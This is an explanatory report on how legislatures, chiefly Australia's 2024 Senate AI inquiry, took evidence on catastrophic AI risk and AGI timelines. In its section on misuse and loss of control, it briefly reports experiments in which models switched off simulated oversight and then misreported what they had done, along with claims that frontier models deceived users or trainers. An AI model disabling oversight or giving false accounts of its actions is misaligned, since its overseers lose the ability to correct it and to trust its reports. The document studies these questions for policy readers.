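# Frontier AI risk testimony in legislatures beyond the United States and United Kingdom, 2023 to 2025

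## Catastrophic AI risk, AGI timelines and how parliaments take evidence

Between 2023 and 2025, scientists, campaigners and technology companies told lawmakers in many countries that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cause a catastrophe, and that systems as capable as people might arrive within years or decades. A lawmaker can accept either claim without the other. During the same period, legislators in capitals including Canberra, Ottawa, Brussels, Seoul and Brasília were deciding whether and how to regulate AI.

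Catastrophic risk means the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to society. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its prospects. Claims about both mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In March 2023 the frontier was GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, but far stronger systems overtook it within a few years. A statute cannot easily refer to "the best model so far", which is one reason drafters turned to thresholds of training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

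### Misuse and loss of control

Witnesses described two main routes to catastrophe. The first is misuse, in which an AI system makes it easier for someone to do deliberate harm, for example with a weapon or a cyberattack. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Neither fact shows that a catastrophe is coming. Someone with instructions for a weapon still needs a laboratory, and researchers find it hard to tell how far such material obstacles still hold attackers back. Defenders can also use the same tools to find vulnerabilities.

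Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, and it does not require a malicious person. Founders of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener already worried about it. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold. The system must be able to undermine control, for example by deceiving its overseers or copying itself to other machines. It must tend to use those abilities for that purpose. And someone must have deployed it with enough access to do damage.

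The tendency could come from an ordinary training mistake. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old place, because it had learned to reach a location rather than fetch the coin. This is harmless in a game, but people who fear loss of control worry about the same mistake in a system that can make long plans and resist correction.

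Some laboratory results point in that direction. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then given false accounts of what they had done. But Bengio and colleagues, using research published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause a real loss of control. Experts disagree about later systems, so a committee that hears only one confident witness hears only one side. Some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others argue that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

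Bias, error and job loss are different problems from catastrophic risk, and much of the AI legislation of the early 2020s started from them. A hiring tool that marks down women, or a chatbot that invents a dosage, harms particular people, and a court or regulator can examine the case afterwards. Lawmakers can respond by regulating how AI is used, and hiring and medicine are typical of the uses many bills call high-risk. Job loss could be vast even if people keep control of AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, though early national studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment.

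The evidence legislators have on catastrophic risk consists largely of laboratory experiments, modelling and argument, rather than case files or employment statistics. The harm might be irreversible by the time anyone could document it. The line between catastrophic risk and ordinary error is blurred, since Bengio and colleagues class both unreliable output and loss of control as malfunctions. The two differ in whether people can still intervene and correct the problem. This distinction is useful for tracing the testimony because an AI law can deal thoroughly with bias without addressing catastrophe.

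### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or some other stated capability will arrive. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though witnesses define it differently. They also phrase their forecasts in ways that sound alike and mean different things:

- "Within 20 years" sets an outer date and leaves out the speaker's confidence. Somebody who used the phrase in 2023 meant any time up to 2043.
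- "A 50% chance by 2035" gives a date and the odds. It also implies an equal chance that AGI will not have arrived by then.
- "Possible in a few years" only declines to rule something out. It fits a 5% chance as well as a 40% one.

A forecaster could truthfully give three different dates for AGI in a single hearing. Suppose she puts the chance of AGI at 10% by 2027, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2043. A reporter could then write that AGI is a few years away or that it is two decades away, and quote her accurately in either case. The 2027 figure may matter most to legislators, because a one-in-ten chance of something drastic before the next election is a reason to prepare, whereas a central estimate of 2035 looks like a later government's problem.

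Forecasts also differ in what they predict. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a survey of AI experts about machines that would do every task better and more cheaply than people. An earlier survey covered only a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Because the surveys used different thresholds, a date from one cannot confirm or correct a date from the other.

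In an older benchmark survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that by 2023 the average date AI researchers gave for human-level performance was 13 to 48 years earlier than a similar group had given fourteen months before, depending on how the question was worded. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues presented four scenarios for 2030 that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) considered plausible, ranging from a halt in progress to AI systems comparable to human-level remote workers.

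By 2026, the earliest dates in the range were very close, but the range was still wide. The survey figures also need careful handling, because respondents probably do not have firm dates in mind when the wording of a question can change their answers by decades.

Across four differently worded questions in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. These percentages are the share of researchers who held that view, not the probability of extinction. Skill at building AI does not guarantee skill at forecasting its effects, but the results do show that serious concern reached well beyond a few famous people.

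### The documents that witnesses cited

Four texts came up again and again in parliamentary evidence, and they support quite different claims.

The earliest is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a campaigning non-profit. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree quickly. More than 31,000 people signed it, by the institute's own count. The request was narrower than its reputation suggests, as the organisers explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they were not seeking to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

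The pause letter also listed measures for legislators: setting up AI regulators, tracking highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, requiring audits, making developers liable for harm, and funding safety research. A witness who cited the letter could therefore be asking for a pause, some of these measures, or both. Members of the European Parliament were among those who replied publicly to the letter.

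Two months later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no measures. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta did. It was kept short because, according to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short statement might open up discussion.

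After the May 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, a member of parliament could no longer dismiss extinction as a worry that nobody in the industry shared. But the statement contains no probability, date or argument, so a witness who cites it to show who is worried still has to explain why. The headline of the press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", while the signatories had agreed only that it belonged among the same priorities.

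Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They included Australia, Brazil, Canada, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. New Zealand joined in October 2024, and Taiwan is not on the list. The governments recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named intentional misuse and issues of control, and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The declaration covers bias, privacy and fairness in a separate passage.

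This helped witnesses, who could now tell members that their own government had acknowledged the danger. But the commitments were loose, and parliaments had not signed them. The governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding and "risk-based policies", accepted that national approaches might differ, and did not promise any particular law.

The Bletchley summit also led to the fourth text, the *International AI Safety Report*. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament announced it as a "State of the Science" report led by Bengio, along with the first AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and advises government. The first edition appeared in January 2025, too late for many of the hearings that followed ChatGPT, and the latest in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel. Its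 reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, as well as civil society groups such as Australia's Good Ancestors Policy.

This is the only one of the four texts that sets out the evidence and the disagreements at length. It makes no policy recommendations, so a witness who proposes a law based on its findings is drawing a conclusion that the report does not. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues left these out of the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks at the frontier. Bengio goes further than the report when he speaks as a researcher. In an interview with Transformer, *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement.

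### How evidence reaches a legislature

In an open inquiry, a chamber gives a committee a subject and a deadline. Anybody may send a written submission, and the committee invites some of the submitters to speak. The committee usually has no draft law to consider. A witness can raise a risk that members had not considered and hope for a paragraph or a recommendation in the final report, though the government is free to ignore both.

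When a committee examines a bill, a witness can ask for a different definition, a wider duty or a new exemption, and a member can propose that wording as an amendment the following week. It is much harder to get the bill to cover a danger that the drafters left out, because many parliaments do not let a committee amend a bill beyond its original scope. Any amendments are also lost if the bill lapses at an election.

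The European Parliament relies heavily on a rapporteur, the member whom a committee appoints to draft its position on a proposed law. The rapporteur negotiates amendments with counterparts from the other political groups and later negotiates the final text with the member states' governments. Experts and lobbyists meet these members and suggest wording to them, often outside any public hearing. This may change the text of a law, but it leaves less of a record than public testimony, so outsiders struggle to establish whose argument prevailed.

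A commissioned study is slower. Some parliaments have a technology assessment office that studies new technologies and reports to members, while others hire outside researchers. The staff choose the questions, interview specialists and compare their answers with the published research. Experts who contribute seldom get to propose a clause in a bill, but they can influence which dangers the study treats as established and which as speculative, and members may rely on that description for years.

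These differences affect what can be inferred when a committee does not discuss extinction. If the committee was examining a narrow bill, the bill's scope may fully explain the omission. But if a year-long open inquiry received several submissions on extinction and its report does not mention the subject, the members had every opportunity to address it and left it out.

### Five steps of uptake

Uptake is the distance that evidence travels in a parliament. It has five steps, each with a simple test.

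| Step | Test |
|---|---|
| Heard | Did a witness or a submission put the claim on the public record? |
| Questioned | Did a member ask about the claim or dispute it? |
| Recorded | Did the committee, rapporteur or office set out the claim in its own report? |
| Recommended | Did that body call for a specific action in response to the risk? |
| Enacted | Does a law that has passed contain a duty or power aimed at the risk? |

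Evidence can skip steps, as when a ministry writes a safety duty into a bill before any witness has spoken and members pass it without a question. When a minority of a committee uses dissenting remarks to ask for action on catastrophic risk, the recommendation is attributed to those members and not to the committee. A committee that describes a claim and rejects it with reasons has reached "recorded", which is further than a committee that hears five witnesses and publishes nothing.

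Testimony can precede a law on frontier models without having caused it. Ministries draft many bills, companies lobby over them, and legislators borrow from other countries. The governments at Bletchley had also agreed to develop policies on these risks, regardless of what their parliaments later heard. Stronger evidence of influence would be a clause that first appears after a hearing and follows a witness's wording, or a member who names the witness when moving an amendment. Without such evidence, the record shows at most that the law was consistent with the testimony.

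Declining to act can be a reasoned judgement. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. If members examined the forecasts, found them too uncertain and chose to fund testing before imposing duties, they took a position on that dilemma, even if later events prove them wrong. A reader can distinguish their decision from inattention only by the reasons they gave at the time.

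## Australia's Senate inquiry: what witnesses said about catastrophic risk

The Australian Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024, mainly to find out how Australia should use AI, as its name suggests. The terms of reference, included in the committee's *Chapter 1* (2024), list bias, discrimination and error as examples of harm and separately cover threats to democracy and the environment, but they do not list catastrophe.

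Witnesses still had room to discuss extinction. The three harms in the terms of reference were only examples, and another item covered international approaches to reducing AI risk, which by then included the Bletchley Declaration.

The committee received 245 public submissions and held six days of hearings between May and September 2024. It then delayed its report by about two months to see whether generative AI would affect the American presidential election, which suggests that members considered deepfakes a more pressing danger than rogue AI. *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), the final report, lists Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party as chair and David Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy chair. Sheldon, Shoebridge and David Pocock, an independent, were the senators who followed up with the safety witnesses in writing.

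### A first attempt in New South Wales

A fairly small circle of people raised catastrophic risk with the Senate. One of them, Greg Sadler, runs Good Ancestors Policy, a charity that works on existential risk, and is the spokesperson for Australians for AI Safety, which organises joint letters from experts. In July 2023 Australians for AI Safety published a letter asking the federal government to take AI safety seriously. In the announcement carried by Medianet (2023), Sadler complained that even the United Nations had recognised the potential for catastrophic or existential risk from AI, while the Australian government would not.

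Three months later, and two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Good Ancestors made the argument to the upper house of the New South Wales parliament, which was running its own AI inquiry. The NSW Legislative Council's *Report on Proceedings Before Portfolio Committee No. 1* (2024) dates the first hearing to 8 March 2024, so the charity's 2023 evidence was a written submission. Good Ancestors Policy's *Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023) is more than twenty pages long and explains the reasoning behind warnings the group later made in Canberra.

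The most developed case in Good Ancestors' submission concerns pandemics. The submission argued that AI systems were close to helping someone design and release a pathogen at least as consequential as COVID-19. It cited an exercise in which students without scientific training spent an hour with a chatbot, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers that were unlikely to screen orders. It also described a drug-discovery system at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals that designed 40,000 lethal molecules in under six hours, some identical to known chemical weapons.

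Both results are about information and design, and neither shows how much nearer to a working weapon AI would bring a novice.

The charity took its date from testimony that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. He said existing AI tools could fill in some of the steps in making a bioweapon that nobody could find on Google or in textbooks. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, to 2025 or 2026, he saw "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in all the rest. The extra safeguards that several developers adopted in 2025 partly support his warning, but a company that cannot rule out that its model gives some help has not found that the model supplies every missing step.

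Good Ancestors Policy also quoted Brian Schmidt, then vice-chancellor of the Australian National University, who said in 2021 that people would be able to create new diseases with mass-market printers within five to ten years. Schmidt was talking about cheap biotechnology rather than AI, but the charity argued that the two trends would reinforce each other.

The Good Ancestors submission had much less evidence for loss of control. Its main example was ChaosGPT, which an anonymous user built in 2023 from AutoGPT, an early program that let a language model act on its own. ChaosGPT's attempts to destroy humanity included looking up nuclear weapons and posting hateful messages on Twitter. Good Ancestors accepted that it failed because it could not carry out sophisticated plans. The submission's only estimate of when a more capable version might succeed was that "it could be soon". Because a person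 deliberately set ChaosGPT up to be destructive, it is better evidence of misuse than of an AI escaping its owner's control.

Australian governments often promise that a human will remain responsible for any decision an AI supports. To show how this could fail, Good Ancestors asked the committee to imagine a chess player with an AI adviser. When the adviser is weak, the player can weigh its suggestion against other moves and explain the choice. As it gets stronger, the player's interventions start to make the moves worse, and eventually the player can no longer say why a suggestion is good. Commercial pressure to run the AI on thousands of games at once makes meaningful review impossible. Good Ancestors argued that people could lose control gradually in this way, without any machine resisting them, because checking its work has become pointless.

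The charity also had a more technical complaint. New South Wales assessed the risk of an AI system by looking at how somebody used it. Good Ancestors wanted a "second axis" for the system itself, since a model that could help build a weapon would be dangerous whatever purpose its buyer had in mind. The remedies followed from this:

- The state should keep new frontier models out of use until their developers could show that unpredictable behaviour was highly unlikely.
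- It should make developers share liability for harm, and ban systems with dangerous capabilities and too few safeguards.
- It should press the federal government to require DNA suppliers abroad to screen their orders, through an import permit system that already existed.
- It should work with other governments on a national laboratory for AI safety.

The last two reappeared in the charity's Senate evidence. They are also the cheapest, and neither requires deciding how likely a catastrophe is.

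Good Ancestors, a charity, bluntly criticised the federal government's attitude to catastrophic AI risks. A Commonwealth discussion paper on AI had left them out. According to the charity, the Chief Scientist's report had placed them at least two or five years away, called them "difficult to forecast" and moved on, while CSIRO, the national science agency, had played down the existential threat because it was not "imminent". An adviser at a public event had compared worrying about these risks to the Wright brothers drawing up rules for a colony on Mars. Good Ancestors replied that the comparison implied a wait of about 150 years, which hardly any expert forecast supported. That objection was reasonable, and being hard to forecast is also a poor reason to ignore a danger that might be two years away.

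The New South Wales committee tabled its report on 25 July 2024, when the Senate inquiry was halfway through its hearings. Copyright Agency's *NSW Parliamentary report on Artificial intelligence in New South Wales* (2024) quotes a recommendation that the state lobby the federal government for stronger protection of creative work. The summary does not cover the committee's views on pandemics or rogue AI.

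### The safety submissions to the Senate

Parliament of Australia's *Appendix 1* lists all 245 submissions. Several came from people and organisations known for work on AI risk: Peter Slattery (no. 18), the Existential Risk Observatory (28), Ready Research (48), Harmony Intelligence (58), Australians for AI Safety (96) and Good Ancestors (105). Hunter Jay, a software engineer, sent a letter (211). These submissions were a small part of the total, and they were not all independent of one another, since Sadler spoke for two of the organisations. Others came from technology companies, unions, universities, finance and medical associations, and many organisations representing musicians, writers and other artists.

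In its Senate submission, the charity Good Ancestors described misuse and loss of control as the main ways AI could become a safety risk (*Commonwealth Senate Inquiry on Adopting AI*). It also reported how the public saw the danger. The submission mainly argued for an Australian AI safety institute, which would evaluate advanced systems, support safety research and work with similar bodies abroad. Good Ancestors again asked for screening of synthetic DNA, this time with practical guidance on which import rules to change.

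More than 40 Australian experts signed the submission from Australians for AI Safety. In the passages quoted in Australians for AI Safety's *AI Experts Call for National Safety Institute*, they say that societies too often learn lessons after something has gone wrong, and that this is unacceptable with systems that "might approach or surpass human-level capabilities". They give no year or probability in these passages, and "might" is a weak claim, probably because stronger wording would not have attracted 40 signatures. They too asked for a safety institute, partly so that Australia would contribute to existing efforts elsewhere.

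Jay was the sole signatory of *Dear Senators, AI is an existential risk*, a letter he has since published. He told the senators that if current trends continued, AI "could kill literally everybody on earth" before they campaigned for re-election in 2031. He said many people played the danger down because it sounded fantastical or because they did not want to seem weird.

Jay wrote in his letter that existing systems posed no existential risk and that the next generation would probably still be tools. He was worried about a later system that would be better than a person at nearly every task and could copy itself and improve without human help. He thought it "plausible" that somebody would build one before 2030. He wrote that such a system would control the future, and that this might turn out very well (he imagined the equivalent of ten billion researchers working on cancer and climate change)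 or very badly.

Whether it turned out badly would depend on training. Developers reward a model when it behaves as they want, and Jay feared that this method would stop working once a model was capable enough to deceive its trainers. He supported this by quoting Paul Christiano, a researcher he credits with inventing the method. But in the quotation Christiano mostly defends the method as a useful fix for simpler problems, so a senator who followed the footnote would have found little explanation of why it should fail in more capable models.

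Jay took his timelines from company leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI might arrive in four or five years. Amodei thought human-level AI could come in two or three years, though he put the odds at perhaps "50-50". Jensen Huang of the chip company NVIDIA expected AI to be "fairly competitive" with people within five years. These forecasts are for three different events, and only Amodei gave odds. All three men know the technology well, but each leads a company whose value depends on investors believing that AI will soon become far more powerful. The surveys of researchers would have given the senators a source with less of a financial stake and a much wider range of dates.

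Like the others, Jay wanted a safety institute, but he proposed a more ambitious one that would assess models, study how to align them with human interests, and work internationally to stop models that failed assessment from being released anywhere in the world. He urged the committee to think of AI as closer to nuclear weapons than to spam or deepfakes. An institute that tests models and gives advice could not block releases worldwide by itself, and Jay did not explain how Australia would persuade the United States or China to accept its assessments.

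### The hearing of 16 August 2024

Sadler appeared before the committee in Canberra on 16 August with Soroush Pour, the chief executive of Harmony Intelligence, a start-up that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft also gave evidence that day, and the senators spent much of their time trying to find out whose data the companies had used to train their models.

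According to Australians for AI Safety, Pour warned that the next generation of models "could pose grave risks to public safety" and that the results could be catastrophic if the government did not work to prevent them. He also made a commercial case for an institute, saying it could help Australia's world-class researchers build an export industry in checking AI systems. The group's account of the hearing includes an estimate that this industry might be worth US$276 billion worldwide by the end of the decade. Pour's company already did this work, so he had some expertise and also stood to gain.

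Sadler focused on government institutions. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) quotes his evidence from the official transcript. Sadler said Australia already had a National AI Centre, but its task of promoting adoption competed with safety. He wanted a separate institute on the British model "to think about these frontier safety risks with next generation models". Jay had made the same point about the National AI Centre in his letter.

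In these passages both men dated the danger to the "next generation" without giving a year. In August 2024 that probably meant a year or two away, though a senator could have understood it differently. This timing is also hard to reconcile with Jay's letter to the same committee, in which he wrote that the next generation would probably be harmless enough. The two views are compatible if Pour meant a cyberattack or a weapon and Jay meant extinction, but a question could have clarified this.

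The questions that left a trace were about something else. When witnesses cannot answer a senator on the spot, they can take the question "on notice" and reply in writing. The Parliament of Australia lists five such replies from Good Ancestors and Harmony Intelligence:

| Senator | What the witnesses answered in writing |
|---|---|
| Sheldon | Workplace participation |
| Pocock | How to regulate deepfakes |
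| Pocock | Funding and structure of an AI safety institute |
| Shoebridge | How to engage government on AI safety issues that cut across policy areas |
| Shoebridge | How the Canadian and European AI acts would apply in Australia |

None of the five questions is about how likely a catastrophe is, when it might come or why the witnesses believed it. The senators were probably more interested in these matters than the list suggests, because a witness can answer a question about odds at the hearing, but nobody can compare two foreign laws from memory. Pocock's reaction also suggests a lack of interest, though. When he heard what Britain and Canada spent on their institutes, he replied, "That seems very doable to me". He also worried that Ed Husic, the minister responsible, was appointing temporary expert panels and had taken no steps towards a permanent body.

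On this evidence, the senators examined the remedy more closely than the forecast, which was a reasonable use of a short session. A senator who thinks the chance of disaster is 1% and a colleague who thinks it is 20% can both decide that a modest testing body is worth the money, without first settling their disagreement about timelines. But their agreement on an institute is little evidence of how they would respond to a more burdensome remedy. To consider a ban on deploying certain models, or a duty on developers to prove them safe, the senators would have had to discuss the probability of disaster openly.

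Microsoft's evidence shows that support for an Australian AI safety institute did not always rest on concern about catastrophic risk. Shortly before Sadler and Pour spoke, Lee Hickin, who led the company's AI policy work in Asia, told the committee that safety institutes were appearing in Britain, the United States, Japan and Korea and that there was value in Australia joining them. He emphasised investment, learning and skills. The campaigners recommended an institute to help prevent a catastrophe, while Microsoft recommended one so that Australia could take part in international discussions.

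After the hearing, Good Ancestors also commented on a package of cyber security bills that a joint committee on intelligence and security began examining in October 2024. In its *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, the charity argued that AI was on track to increase attackers' abilities dramatically, while defenders would still have to secure whole systems. Sadler was more willing to give a date outside parliament. Before the 2025 election, he wrote in The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* that it was "realistic" to expect transformative AI during the next term of government, or by about 2028, though he added that experts differed on the timing.

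### Surveys of Australian opinion

The safety witnesses emphasized public concern. They relied mainly on University of Queensland research in which 80% of Australians thought AI risk was a global priority. Asked what the government should focus on, most respondents chose "preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes". Australians for AI Safety reported these results without the sample size or full question wording. Good Ancestors links to what appears to be the same survey and describes it as representative of Australian adults. The campaigners also cited a poll by the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, which found that more than half of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits.

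In its New South Wales submission, Good Ancestors Policy had reported that one in five Australians saw a risk of human extinction from AI within 20 years, and that 57% expected AI to create more problems than it solved. The one-in-five figure is consistent with the 80% figure, because people can want a government to guard against something they do not expect to happen. But the 80% covers anyone worried about AI risk, including people thinking of scams or their jobs. The second Queensland question is more useful to the campaigners because it explicitly mentions catastrophe.

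Politicians can learn from such polls that voters would probably not object to spending on safety. The polls are not evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because most respondents know no more about frontier models than the senators did.

### Witnesses with other priorities

Much of the opposition to the safety witnesses came from people who also wanted tougher rules but were worried about harms that had already happened. In its *Submission to Inquiry on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Human Rights Law Centre started from misinformation, sexual deepfakes and discrimination in policing and healthcare, and asked for risk-based regulation grounded in human rights law. At the first hearing, on 20 May, Australia's chief scientist, Cathy Foley, told senators to look at bias and at advertising that uses AI to target people by their behaviour. According to Brookes's *Foley bells the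 cat on tech's transparency problem*, she said, "We need to get down to a granular level".

Digital Rights Watch's *Submission* (2024) went further and attacked the motives behind talk of catastrophe. It argued that much of the hype about AI, "both negative and positive", served companies that stood to profit from widespread use of their products under light regulation, and that Australia should not let industry leaders shape its laws. This criticism applies directly to Jay's footnote about Altman, Amodei and Huang. It weakens the rest of the case less, since researchers and charities with nothing to sell shared the worry, and a chief executive can have a selfish reason for saying something true. The safety witnesses also asked for more than light regulation, particularly in New South Wales, where Good Ancestors wanted to criminalise some AI systems.

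The two camps also overlapped. Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney led a submission from a national research centre on automated decision-making. *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (Weatherall, Angus and colleagues, 2024) began with problems that researchers had studied for years but not solved: bias, opaque decisions, cheaply produced abusive content and the concentration of power. It then listed less well understood risks. These included systems that string tasks together with little supervision, which raised the question of how people could keep them working towards legitimate goals. The list also included frontier models whose abilities had surprised experts and which had sometimes deceived users.

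Weatherall and colleagues described the loss-of-control problem in milder language, without mentioning extinction or offering a date. They said AI could cause harm so quickly and on such a scale that it would be unwise to rely on court cases afterwards. They wanted developers to reduce risks while designing a system and to keep monitoring it once it was in use. Based on this submission, a senator could have supported a fair part of the campaigners' programme without accepting any forecast about AGI.

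Some witnesses used the term "existential risks" to mean different things. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 2* quotes the Law Council of Australia, which used the term for concerns about "what it means to be human" and how people relate to machines. These are philosophical questions unrelated to human extinction, but a committee member skimming the evidence could easily have thought that lawyers and safety campaigners were raising the same issue.

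Anton van den Hengel, chief scientist of the University of Adelaide's machine learning institute, told the committee on 16 July that a "focus on risk instead of opportunity" had made Australia slow to adopt AI and benefit from it, while Canada, Singapore and South Korea were investing heavily (University of Adelaide, *‘AI is the technology of our time’*, 2024). He wanted Australia to build its own large language model to keep the skills in the country. Shoebridge objected that workers remembered earlier promises of retraining that nobody had kept. Van den Hengel replied that industries such as garment-making had left for countries with better productivity, and that AI was Australia's chance to improve its own.

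He was making a claim about the drawbacks of caution and did not try to show that the catastrophic scenarios were wrong. His diagnosis is also open to doubt. A 2023 government discussion paper, quoted by the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, partly attributed the country's low adoption of AI to a lack of public trust, and Sadler argued that the government would miss its economic goals unless it could convince people that it was making AI safe. If distrust is holding Australians back, visible work on safety might speed adoption up, but more talk of danger could slow it further if businesses hesitate because of officials' repeated warnings. Neither man gave the committee a way to tell which was true, although they agreed that a country with no part in developing or testing the technology would have very little say over it.

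## What Australia's Senate committee and government did with the evidence

The Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence gave catastrophic risk four paragraphs in its final report of November 2024 and made no recommendation specifically about it. The committee recommended a law that would have covered the largest AI models, but mostly for reasons other than catastrophic risk. The government funded a small safety institute instead of proposing that law. It announced binding rules for frontier developers only in November 2026, after an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website.

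### Four paragraphs on catastrophic risk

The four paragraphs on frontier models (2.36 to 2.39) come after longer passages on bias, transparency, privacy and deepfakes. In one, the senators defined frontier models as general-purpose systems that could severely threaten public safety and global security. Their examples were systems that could design chemical weapons, exploit weaknesses in safety-critical software, mass-produce persuasive disinformation or evade human control. The other three cover the Bletchley Declaration and what Good Ancestors thought Australia had promised by signing it.

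This is a fair summary of a diplomatic document, but it leaves out the witnesses' arguments. The senators did not explain how an AI system might come to do any of these things, how likely that was, or who disagreed. By comparison, they spent fourteen paragraphs on privacy and data security.

Human extinction does not come up in the chapter on risks. The chapter's only reference to "existential" risk, apart from one organisation's name in a footnote, is a philosophical one by the Law Council.

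The committee gave its own view in paragraph 2.157, accepting that frontier models might "pose severe threats to public safety and global security", for instance by designing chemical weapons. It also called preventing the use of AI for "problematic and catastrophic purposes" a key consideration for regulators, so the senators were treating catastrophic misuse as a reason to regulate. But "purposes" covers only what people intend to do with AI. The conclusion left out the possibility of an AI evading human control, which the committee's definition had included.

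The committee did not discuss AGI timelines in its chapters on definitions and regulation. It defined AGI as a field of research into systems with human-like intelligence, and added that people would recognise it from films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. It also quoted Amazon Web Services, which calls AGI "theoretical". The senators had Hunter Jay's letter, which suggested that somebody might build such a system before 2030, but they neither repeated his date nor gave a reason for doubting it. They had eight months and an open inquiry in which to respond, so it seems they left the claim unaddressed rather than considering and rejecting it.

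In one sentence at the end of a passage on auditing, the committee noted that several participants wanted a body such as an AI safety institute to oversee AI and evaluate models. It gave no opinion on the idea. The footnotes cite Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors and six submissions, including those from Australians for AI Safety and the consulting company Infosys.

### General-purpose models as a "high-risk use"

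In September 2024, while the inquiry was still running, the government published a proposals paper on ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. Developers and deployers would have to test their systems before and after release, tell users and authorities how the systems worked, and take responsibility for managing the risks. The government listed catastrophic harm, "such as via weaponisation", among its reasons for acting before anything went wrong. It asked whether to add the guardrails to existing laws, pass a framework law that would amend them, or pass a new AI Act covering the whole economy.

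The committee chose the AI Act (recommendation 1) because it thought piecemeal changes would leave gaps. It wanted the Act to define high-risk uses by general principles, with an open-ended list of examples (recommendation 2) that included general-purpose models such as large language models (recommendation 3).

The last of these recommendations brought a concern about frontier models into a scheme built around uses. Under such a scheme, the duties that apply to a system depend on what it is for. A system for choosing job applicants carries one set of duties, while one for recommending films may carry none. A developer releasing a large language model can't usefully say what it is for, because its customers have not yet decided what to do with it. Some respondents to the government's earlier consultation had made a related complaint, that a scheme based on predictable risks would miss the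 unpredictable ones, particularly in frontier models.

Recommendation 3 is oddly worded, because a model isn't a use. But it would have made companies such as Google subject to the duties on testing, transparency and accountability before anybody had chosen a purpose for their models. Good Ancestors had made a similar proposal to New South Wales, to assess the system as well as the use.

The senators' reasons were mostly different from the charity's. They complained about the developers' secrecy, market power, record of avoiding accountability and use of copyrighted and personal material without permission. They were also annoyed by the companies' evasive answers at the hearings. The only reason obviously connected to catastrophe was the breadth and scale of what people could do with the models. The committee thought any firm rich enough to build such a model could afford to comply.

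These reasons affect what a regulator would test for. In its proposals paper, the government described testing as a way to make sure that systems "perform as intended and meet appropriate performance metrics". A chatbot that gives accurate answers about nerve agents could do well on that test. To catch it, the regulator would also have to test for dangerous capabilities, which the committee didn't ask for. The committee also didn't distinguish frontier models from much weaker general-purpose ones, as the EU's AI Act does by placing extra duties on the most capable models.

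The other ten recommendations, none of which addresses frontier safety, cover Australia's own AI capability (recommendation 4), workers (5 to 7), the creative industries (8 to 10), automated decisions (11 and 12) and AI infrastructure such as data centres (13).

### What individual senators added

David Pocock supported all the recommendations but thought some needed "to go further, faster". He asked the government to introduce a guardrails bill in the next sitting period and to fund a national AI safety centre in the next budget. He wanted the centre because of growing concern about safety and to keep Australia at the forefront of AI research. He relied on Sadler's evidence about next-generation models but did not discuss extinction or a date. His call for the centre was still the only recommendation from a committee member that clearly followed from the safety witnesses' testimony.

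The Greens added four recommendations of their own. The government later answered these under data centres, AI capability, workers, copyright and automated decisions. It listed none of them under AI safety, which suggests that they addressed other problems.

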